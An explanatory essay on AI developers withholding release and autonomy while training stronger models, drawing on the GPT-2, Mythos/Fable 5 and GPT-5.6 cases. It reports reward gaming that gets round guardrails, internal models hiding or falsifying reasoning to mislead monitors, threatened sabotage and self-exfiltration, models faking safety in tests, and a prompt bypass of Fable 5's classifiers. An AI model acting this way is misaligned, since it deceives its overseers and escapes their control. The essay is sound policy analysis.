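# Withholding release and autonomy while continuing to train stronger AI models

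## What is held back and what continues

Partial restraint means continuing to train stronger AI models while keeping them from the public, limiting who may use them, or requiring a person's approval before they act. A single company can do this, and so could several states running a joint project. It lies between releasing each new model once it has passed its tests and not training stronger models at all.

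By late 2026, people inside the leading AI companies were arguing about withholding models while continuing to train stronger ones. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they have released. Outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, and the developer can still release it later. But the developer also stores and tests the model, usually puts it to work, and may use it to build its successor. Anyone who has to carry out or judge such a policy therefore needs to know whether a capability held in reserve (one that a developer has trained and kept, but withholds from some or all uses) is safer than a capability nobody built. Much of the answer depends on how developers make and run these models.

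### Training, weights and agents

A language model is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, runs huge amounts of text through the function and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to make it slightly better at predicting the next word. OpenAI made its 2019 model GPT-2 this way, with 1.5 billion numbers and the text of 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 could also translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way, though nobody had trained it for those tasks. This matters for restraint because developers mostly cannot choose to leave dangerous abilities out of a model, and they learn what it can do by testing it.

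Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model's parameters to favour whatever scored well. Mills describes it as one of the techniques behind the recent rapid gains. A known defect is that more capable models get better at earning the score without doing the task as intended, sometimes by getting round a safety guardrail.

Training a model produces numbers called weights, which are stored in an enormous file. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. A company that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download.

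An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a computer or a web browser. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person's approval. A developer can use the same weights to answer a question in a chat window or to run an agent that spends a day changing a company's code. Because the difference lies in the software and permissions around the weights, the developer can restrict autonomy without retraining the model, but a thief who copies the weights can ignore the restriction.

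Internal deployment means making a model available only within the organisation that developed it. Every model goes through some of this. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini each spend months in internal use before release. Most of this use is necessary testing and refinement, but outsiders know little about the rest. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, acknowledges a significant information gap about how companies structure their internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies an unclear boundary between "research", which rules tend to exempt, and "deployment", which they cover, so a model doing daily operational work inside a company may escape the rules altogether.

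### Four things a developer can limit

A developer can restrict four things: a model's training, its use by staff, its autonomy and outside access to it. The developer can tighten any one of these restrictions without changing the other three.

Limits on training delay, shrink or cancel the next run. Limits on staff use determine who inside the company may run a finished model, and for what. They range from keeping the weights in storage, with access for only a few testers, to letting every engineer use the model all day, including for work on the next model. Limits on autonomy determine which actions need a person's approval, and a developer may set them differently for its own staff and for customers. A developer can also withhold a model from outsiders entirely, give access to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or release it through a public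 service or published weights.

Public debate tends to focus on less precise measures. Here is what three of them do at each of the four points if a developer applies them literally and adds nothing else.

| | Ban on release | Ban on agents | Halt to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Use by staff | Continues | Continues, but only for answers and advice | Continues with existing models |
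| Autonomy | No limit inside the company | Stops | No limit on existing models |
| Outside access | Stops for new models | Continues, but only for answers and advice | Continues for existing models |

A ban on release restricts only outside access. Someone who hears that a company has "held back" a model still doesn't know whether 50 or 5,000 employees are running it, or whether it has permission to change the company's code overnight. Of the three measures (withholding release, limiting autonomy and halting training), only a halt to training prevents a stronger model from being created, but it doesn't restrict existing models. A company could halt training and give its best unreleased model more autonomy on the same day.

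Anyone drafting a ban on agents would need to decide whether it covers training, because reinforcement learning often trains a model by letting it act with tools in practice environments. A developer that bans agents but continues this training still has agents running on its computers, though they are kept away from real work.

The rows can also affect one another. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment. When staff use the strongest model to speed up research, they help determine which models the company will have next year and how soon. A release ban that still allows staff to use the model may therefore do nothing to slow the next one.

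### GPT-2 and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI tried a temporary release ban in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the model in stages, starting with a version with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied the model under agreement with OpenAI. Cornell University, for instance, studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists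 might use the model.

OpenAI monitored public forums during those nine months and found no direct misuse, though it did find people discussing it, most of whom showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues added that state-backed groups and other skilled attackers are much harder to observe. It is difficult to tell whether the delay worked or the fear was exaggerated, because the public had only the smaller versions throughout the monitoring, and nobody could test what would have happened if the largest version had been released immediately.

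A developer may not be able to keep a capability to itself for long. OpenAI knew from the start that others could reproduce its results, and mainly wanted to limit who did so first and allow time for discussion. Before the nine months were over, a student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University had each replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided against publishing after talking to other researchers, but the Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after only 12 days.

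Still, OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-2 were sound for that model. It produced text when somebody typed a prompt, and it had no tools. A copy on OpenAI's servers was a danger to almost nobody, so withholding the release prevented nearly all of the potential harm.

Safe Superintelligence took the idea much further. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, started the company in 2024, planning to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The company says it has "one goal and one product", and that having no product cycles protects its work from short-term commercial pressure. It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. In terms of the four limits, the plan allows no outside access and leaves training to the company's own judgement.

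Selling nothing may help a company train models. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever argued that rivals spend much of their computing power on serving customers and much of their staff's time on product features, so his company's $3 billion went further in research than the totals suggested. Patel objected that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. That is a fair reason to doubt that Sutskever's company could keep up, but computers that are not serving customers are still available for research. However, a company with no sales has to find all its money elsewhere.

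By then Sutskever was no longer sure of the plan. Asked whether the company still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he said "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of market competition, but he now gave more weight to deploying AI incrementally, because people cannot picture a powerful system from reading an essay about it. He thought that most people who work on AI cannot picture it either. Patel gave a different reason for release: aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and it is unclear why AI should be an exception. Sutskever replied that he would release a superintelligence gradually in any case, and that the open question was what to release first. Patel's comparison is weaker for a system whose early failures might be very large, but a developer that keeps a model in-house does lose the chance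 to find and fix failures through public use.

Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported that SSI said it could now increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total raised at $7 billion and the staff at over 50. One investor, Gavin Baker, had said that SSI would launch its first language model within days, but it appears that no launch had been publicly reported by early December. Globes also wrote that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, which suggests that SSI faces commercial pressure even without customers.

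### Why an unreleased model can endanger outsiders

OpenAI in 2019 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024 both treated release as the moment when the risk to the public begins, or at least the moment that most needs care. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* is the most direct challenge to that assumption. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published it in January 2025.

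METR was criticising pre-deployment testing, which checks a model and the developer's security shortly before public release. The safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind centred on this testing, and METR admitted that much of the work of outside evaluators, including its own, did too. Manufacturers similarly crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards, and run clinical trials of drugs and medical devices before selling them. This makes sense when the main risk is to the consumer. A car with bad brakes doesn't endanger the public while it is in the factory, so testing it just before it leaves is early enough.

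METR argued that powerful AI is different because merely possessing a model, or using it in-house, can endanger people who have never heard of it. An intruder may steal the weights, or steal the methods used to produce them and train a similar model. Testing how the model behaves towards customers does little to reduce this risk, and a thief can run stolen weights without the account checks and filters that protect a public service. Withholding a model may make it a more attractive target. Delaney and Acharya observe that an adversary who waits to steal a model until its public release remains months behind, so one who wants to reach the frontier has to steal internal models. They also cite an accidental leak in July 2025, when a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency exposed access to at least 52 internal models of the AI company xAI.

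A developer's own employees might also use a model for their own ideological or practical ends. METR doubted that society wants a small group of people deciding in secret how to use an extremely powerful system, even if they all follow company policy. Testing a model after staff have begun using it is too late to prevent either problem.

The remaining danger is that a model working as an agent inside the company might pursue goals its developer never intended. METR listed sabotage of AI research, self-exfiltration (the model copying its own weights to hardware outside the developer's control) and attempts to win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training, before there is a finished model to test.

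The evidence for these three dangers was unequal when METR wrote. Theft and insider abuse threaten anything valuable, so expecting them requires no special theory of AI. The claim about unintended goals was a forecast, and the post offered no experiment to support it. The forecast looks better supported now, because Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety events to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

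METR considered pre-deployment testing probably necessary because it can stop, for example, outsiders using a public service for cybercrime, but it wanted developers to shift their main effort earlier. It said developers should forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. They should also secure model weights before making more powerful models, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and monitor that use. METR compared AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and to developers of nuclear technology, who must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

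METR also asked for more openness. If people know that image generators can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene, they can learn to distrust pictures, but if a developer keeps the ability secret, the public will be unprepared when someone misuses it. METR conceded, however, that hiding a model's existence gives some protection against theft, so a developer has a legitimate reason to keep quiet. It may also have a commercial reason, since a model that speeds up research is worth more to a company when its competitors cannot buy it, as Delaney and Acharya argue. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is withholding a model out of caution or for commercial advantage.

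### The dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Nearly two years after METR's post, on 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills's sources said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the models' abilities were already public. A mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

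Part of the reason was the reward-gaming that comes with reinforcement learning, and part was that a long-used safety check had begun to fail. Researchers had relied on models writing out their reasoning step by step so that a monitor could spot plans to break the rules. The most advanced internal models reportedly show less of their reasoning, hide it entirely, or write a false version to mislead the monitor. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

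People who agreed on this much disagreed about what to do. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, perhaps letting outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. They disagreed because some insiders think researchers will find a way to control such models and others are not convinced.

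The internal-only proposal fits the reported problem poorly. Mills describes a fear that the developers cannot control the model, and an internal-only policy leaves it running among the people and computers that produce the next one. The policy would better address a fear that criminals would misuse an otherwise obedient model, since keeping it inside the company would prevent most such misuse unless the model were stolen. The best reply is probably that researchers need access to strong models to learn how to control them. That would justify keeping some models for study, but it would not by itself justify putting them to general use inside the company or training stronger ones. Some employees also told Axios that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and an internal-only policy leaves those executives in control of the models.

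The Axios story relies on anonymous sources and gives no count of how many favour each course. It also doesn't explain how the containment tests worked, so readers cannot judge how accurate "difficult, if not impossible" is. But some senior people have voiced similar concern under their own names. Anthropic's alignment lead, who heads its work on making models behave as intended, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

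OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of its releases. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. METR had made a similar argument in January 2025. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, but it did not promise to stop training. It also said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Of the measures the two spokespeople described, that delay is the only one that clearly took effect before the model existed.

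## Choosing who outside gets access, and for how long

A developer can keep a finished model from everyone outside, let anyone download the weights, or choose something in between. Wider access includes more people who might misuse the model, but also more who might find its faults or use it to defend themselves. Some of these choices are much easier to reverse than others, which matters a great deal when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is.

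### From no access to published weights

If no outsider has access to the model, only employees and people who steal it can misuse it. The developer can grant access at any time, so this choice is the easiest to reverse. Its main drawback is that people who will later have to defend against attackers with similar models can't use this one to prepare. Nobody outside can check the developer's description of the model either.

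Limited access lets some defenders prepare without also giving the model to criminals. The developer chooses the organisations, binds them to terms of use and can monitor what they do. But a bank is more likely to be chosen than a volunteer who maintains a widely used code library, even though both face the same attackers. The developer can cut off a partner at once but can't take back what the partner has learned. Each new partner also brings employees whose accounts an intruder could take over.

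When the public uses a model through a hosted service, filters between the model and its users block the misuse they detect. The filters also block some harmless requests, and the developer may have to keep and inspect customers' data to catch what they miss. The developer can still withdraw the model, but this is expensive once customers rely on it. By then, rivals may also have trained their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation.

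Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or prevent misuse. Anyone with the file can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see who is running the model. But researchers can study the model without asking permission, and no company or government can later cut off defenders' access. Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. In 2023, Meta meant to share the weights of its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but they leaked about a week after the announcement.

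A developer can also offer the same model at two levels of access. Anthropic has done this since June 2026, with a filtered version for everyone and a less restricted one for vetted organisations.

### Claude Mythos, from internal use to general sale

Anthropic's Mythos class of models went through three of these four choices in 15 weeks. According to the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanied the model, early signs in training suggested very strong general abilities. For the first time, the company therefore held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for unintended and harmful behaviour, before it let staff use a model widely. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

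Tests then showed that Mythos Preview could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided against general release largely for this reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require that decision, and Anthropic judged catastrophic risk from the model to be low.

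On 7 April, Anthropic instead gave the model to a group of defenders through *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It was in a hurry because it expected others to catch up, writing in the announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

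Early in June the programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, an upgrade of Mythos Preview that Anthropic released to Glasswing partners the same day with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient.

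The new safeguards, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), were the deciding factor. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange for signs of a harmful hacking task. When a classifier detects one, it blocks Fable 5 from answering and the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who finds a small gap in the filter is likely to get answers only to those requests and not to dangerous ones.

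*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article about a later Claude model, lists longtime users' complaints about frequent refusals of innocent science questions, a high price, and Anthropic's 30-day retention of customers' data. Anthropic uses the stored data to investigate attempts to get around the filters.

### How large the jump was, and what defenders did with the time

Two days after Fable 5's launch, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The review separates finding a flaw in software from exploiting it (working out how to turn a known flaw into an attack), and an attacker needs to do both.

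Mythos Preview was a clear jump in exploitation ability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models roughly equal, which Epoch AI attributed partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum score. In one of the simulated network attacks run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had succeeded. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving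 rapidly.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had just brought a large amount of free computing to the search, so the partners may have found more because they looked harder. In curl, one of the world's most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

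If weaker models can already find many of the flaws, withholding Mythos Preview mainly denied attackers a fast way to exploit them. That was still a substantial benefit. Epoch AI thought that if the model had been widely available, defenders would probably have had to patch much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

The defenders were slowest at patching. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quoted the next day, the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or about 6%. It knew of patches for 75 of the 530 most serious flaws it had disclosed, or 14%. Some maintainers asked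 Anthropic to disclose flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches, according to a passage of the company's report reposted on longform.social.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Garrity (2026), who has tracked the project since its launch, found that Anthropic did not update its list of disclosed flaws from 22 May until around the end of August.

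The May figures cover only the programme's first six weeks and leave out the partners' own software, so they probably understate what Glasswing achieved. Even so, they suggest that a head start most helps defenders who have the staff to use it, and many open-source projects don't. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 18 days after publishing the figures. So few of the open-source projects had fixed their flaws by then that Anthropic must have been relying mainly on its classifiers.

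### US restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Until June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made these choices themselves. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models count. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and could choose those partners together with the government. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models, but that wording doesn't remove any powers that agencies already have under other laws.

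The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

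News reports differed on whether Lutnick had given a reason. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), drawing on a copy that Bloomberg had seen, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, which were to last "until further notice". Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he had cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both accounts are probably fair. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, Lutnick relied partly on a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching such users. He therefore identified the users he was worried about, but not what was wrong with the model. Anthropic complained of this omission in its *Statement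 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The trouble came from a bypass that researchers at Amazon had found. Their prompts got Fable 5 past its safeguards, and it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack code. It argued that if a narrow bypass like this justified a recall, no company could release a new model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration thought Amazon had raised a concern and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

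On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

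The government's legal authority for the order was questionable. Mayer Brown notes that the department had long held that using software remotely on a company's servers was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give it this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objected that the government had withdrawn a technology worldwide "through a secret letter issued without warning".

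In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to around 20 companies whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI confirmed the request in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the launch announcement for the strongest version, but objected to such restrictions as a long-term practice because they keep the best tools from cyber defenders and others. In OpenAI's tests, the model could identify bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but could not produce a complete working attack on its own.

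The public launch followed on 9 July, after government testing and meetings with officials. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The official was formally right about GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had watched the government force a rival's best models offline two weeks before, so its consent was barely voluntary.

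Neither restriction limited training. The Fable order briefly applied inside Anthropic because it covered the company's foreign employees, but their American colleagues could still use the model for anything.

### The dispute over the internal-public gap

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. Delaying a release widens this gap unless the developer also slows its own work.

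People who accept a wider gap want time for defenders to search their software for flaws before attackers get the same tool, and for the developer to build and test filters. The Mythos case supports at least the argument about filters. In April, Anthropic had no safeguards it considered sufficient. In the month before the June launch, it doubled the number of people working on them, and outside testers and its own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break them.

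But the head start was short. On 26 June, 11 weeks after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws in a browser's code, while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic's own models kept improving too. In June, Mythos Preview's score on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks, was 29.2%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page now gives 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, a model outside the restricted Mythos class, when run without safeguards. The tasks may have changed, so the exact difference is uncertain. Still, an ability that seemed exceptional in April had become fairly ordinary for a leading model by the end of the year. A delay can protect the public for some months, but after that protection depends on filters and patches.

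*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, recommends that developers not delay public deployment unless they also slow development and internal deployment. It was written around late June 2026, when both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were under restriction. The author's main concern is an AI takeover, either by a misaligned model or on behalf of a small group of people. The author expects the decisive step to happen inside the company, when staff let one model build its successor, so checks at release would come too late.

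Delaying release also has drawbacks. If the public sees only old models, citizens and governments may not understand how far AI has come until it is too late to respond well. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario the author uses as an illustration, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the rapid progress, which contributes to a lack of effective action. A wide gap between internal and public models also puts the strongest tools in fewer hands. It keeps outsiders from using them in ways that could reduce the danger, such as doing AI safety research and helping people reason and coordinate. The author guesses that limited access like Glasswing's misses most of the benefits of wider access.

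A developer can reduce the first of these drawbacks without releasing anything. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it published a system card of more than 200 pages, so anyone could find out roughly what the model could do. Reading about a model is a poor substitute for using it, as the author would reply and Sutskever came to think. But publishing test results takes little effort and gives governments and software makers some warning.

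The essay also warns that a delay can make the eventual change larger. Whether it does depends on the schedule. Suppose a developer finishes a stronger model every three months. If it releases each one nine months late, the public stays nine months behind but still moves up in three-month steps. If it releases nothing for nine months and then releases its newest model, the public has to absorb nine months of progress at once. The author concedes that a steady lag might be the best protection against catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term, since defenders would always have better models than attackers. But keeping to it would take discipline and cost a lot of revenue, and if the developer's discipline failed, the public would get the large jump.

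Misuse is the most obvious objection to early release. The author thinks that models at the Mythos level pose little catastrophic risk, and that delaying more dangerous ones would probably help over weeks or months. The benefit of delay is less clear over one to five years, because gradual release lets people learn about the risks and equips more defenders. Biology may differ from hacking. Biological weapons are probably harder to defend against, but refusing dangerous biology questions hinders defenders less than refusing hacking questions does, because security teams often need the same skills as attackers.

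The author doubts that better testing would make the dispute unnecessary, because developers might still delay the release of safe models and probably couldn't withhold a dangerous superhuman model for ever. The author thinks Mythos Preview should have been released soon after training, so needless delays may have already begun. A dangerous model might pass the tests by pretending to be safe, or outmanoeuvre the people who decide on its release. Competition would push those people to release something so useful, and the model or a thief might get the weights out anyway.

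The author thinks faster AI research is plausibly the biggest downside of public release. Rivals can use a public model to automate parts of their own research, or train their models on its answers. Stronger AI then arrives sooner, and the leading developer loses some of the lead time it might have used for safety. The author currently guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this harm, and that developers might reduce the harm by blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. Both the benefits and the harm are large and unmeasured, and the essay estimates neither. Someone who thinks the leader would use its lead well could reasonably conclude that the harm is greater.

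The author also accepts that delaying release might be a political step towards delaying development, and asks people who support it for this reason to admit that, at least to themselves.

The essay is most persuasive about delays that withhold a whole model. It counts Mythos as unreleased after four months. That is true of Mythos Preview, but the public could use Fable 5, a model of the same class, for three days in June and again from 1 July. Anthropic withheld the model's most dangerous hacking skills and let people use its other abilities. This narrows the gap in access for coding, science and ordinary work, but leaves it wide where misuse would do the most damage. Anthropic now does this routinely, selling Fable 5.2 to everyone and offering the same model with fewer restrictions, as Mythos 5.2, to security teams and life scientists who pass its checks. However, the approach depends entirely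 on the filters, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find broad ways to bypass them.

### What should end a delay

A sound delay needs a named hazard, a safeguard or patch that addresses it, and a set date when someone must review the decision. None of the three delays in 2026 began with all of these.

| Delay | Hazard named at the start | What came before wider access | Date set at the start |
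|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | Classifiers on Fable 5 | None in the system card |
| Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July | Possible military-intelligence use, with no specific fault | A new classifier and government tests | None ("until further notice") |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July | Security concerns in general | Government tests and meetings | "In the coming weeks" |

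Developers can't fix a hazard that nobody has identified. On 12 June Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order, and it used its first public statement to argue that the problem was trivial. Once the company and the government were both examining Amazon's findings, engineers had a specific behaviour to block, and the controls ended within three weeks of the original letter.

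The hazard also needs a threshold. People will probably find some bypass for every model, so no developer could meet a condition such as "no known bypass". Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a bypass on four things: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack requires, and how easily other people could discover it. With an agreed scale, a government could announce in advance what score would justify a recall. According to Anthropic, Amazon's bypass would have scored low on the first measure, because much weaker models could do the same thing.

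If a safeguard doesn't match the hazard, the delay can end with the danger still in place. Filters are meant to stop customers from misusing a company's own service. They don't protect unpatched software from the next unfiltered model. Anthropic justified the Mythos delay partly as time for the software industry to prepare, then ended the delay for the public when the filters were ready. That may have been the right decision, but the people fixing open-source software lost their head start when they had patched 6% of the flaws disclosed to them. A developer that delays release to allow time for patching should track how many serious flaws have working fixes that users have installed, and pay for more of that work if the number barely rises. Neither filters nor patches will help if the concern is that the developer can't control the model.

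Without a review date, a delay tends to last as long as it suits whoever controls it. A company that profits from having the best model to itself has little reason to finish the safeguards, while one that needs revenue may release the model before they work. Government control of access has the same problem. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", so a power company on the list could not confidently plan its defences around Mythos 5. If the developer published the hazard and a review date, outsiders could also check whether it was working on the fix it had promised, which would help them tell caution from commercial advantage.

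After the review, the developer may release the model, release it with one ability filtered out, widen the list of partners, or extend the delay because the fix has failed a test. It should also check whether a rival now offers the same ability without comparable safeguards, in which case the delay protects very little. If it extends the delay, it should decide whether to pause internal use and hold off on the next training run too, because the gap will probably be wider at the next review if they continue.

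## Securing the weights before training

A developer can decide whether to release a model after seeing what it can do, but it has to start securing the weights earlier, because a thief can copy them as soon as they exist and the strongest protections may take years to put in place.

### Why the end of a run is too late

During a training run, the computers regularly save the weights so that a breakdown doesn't waste weeks of work. Each saved version, called a checkpoint, is a working model, and one from late in the run may be almost as capable as the finished model. A thief could therefore steal a valuable model before the developer has finished testing it or decided whether to release it.

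*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why thieves would want a model's weights. Building a frontier model from scratch takes enormous amounts of computing power and data, as well as the methods to use them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only hardware to run them and the model's architecture (the design that determines how the weights fit together), which the weights may reveal. RAND estimated at the time that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

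The thief can also run the model without the developer's safeguards. Filters such as Fable 5's classifiers remain on the developer's servers, and further training can remove any refusals the model has learned. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

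If a developer finds out after training that its security is too weak, the surest remedy is to delete the weights, but few companies would destroy something that cost them so much. Before training, the developer has better options. It can train a weaker model, or it can wait until its security is ready, as Anthropic says it did with one recent model. That wait may be long if the developer hasn't already started preparing. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting training methods, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) advise companies that may eventually need the strongest protection to start planning secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, even if full protection is years away.

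### Stolen methods can outlast stolen weights

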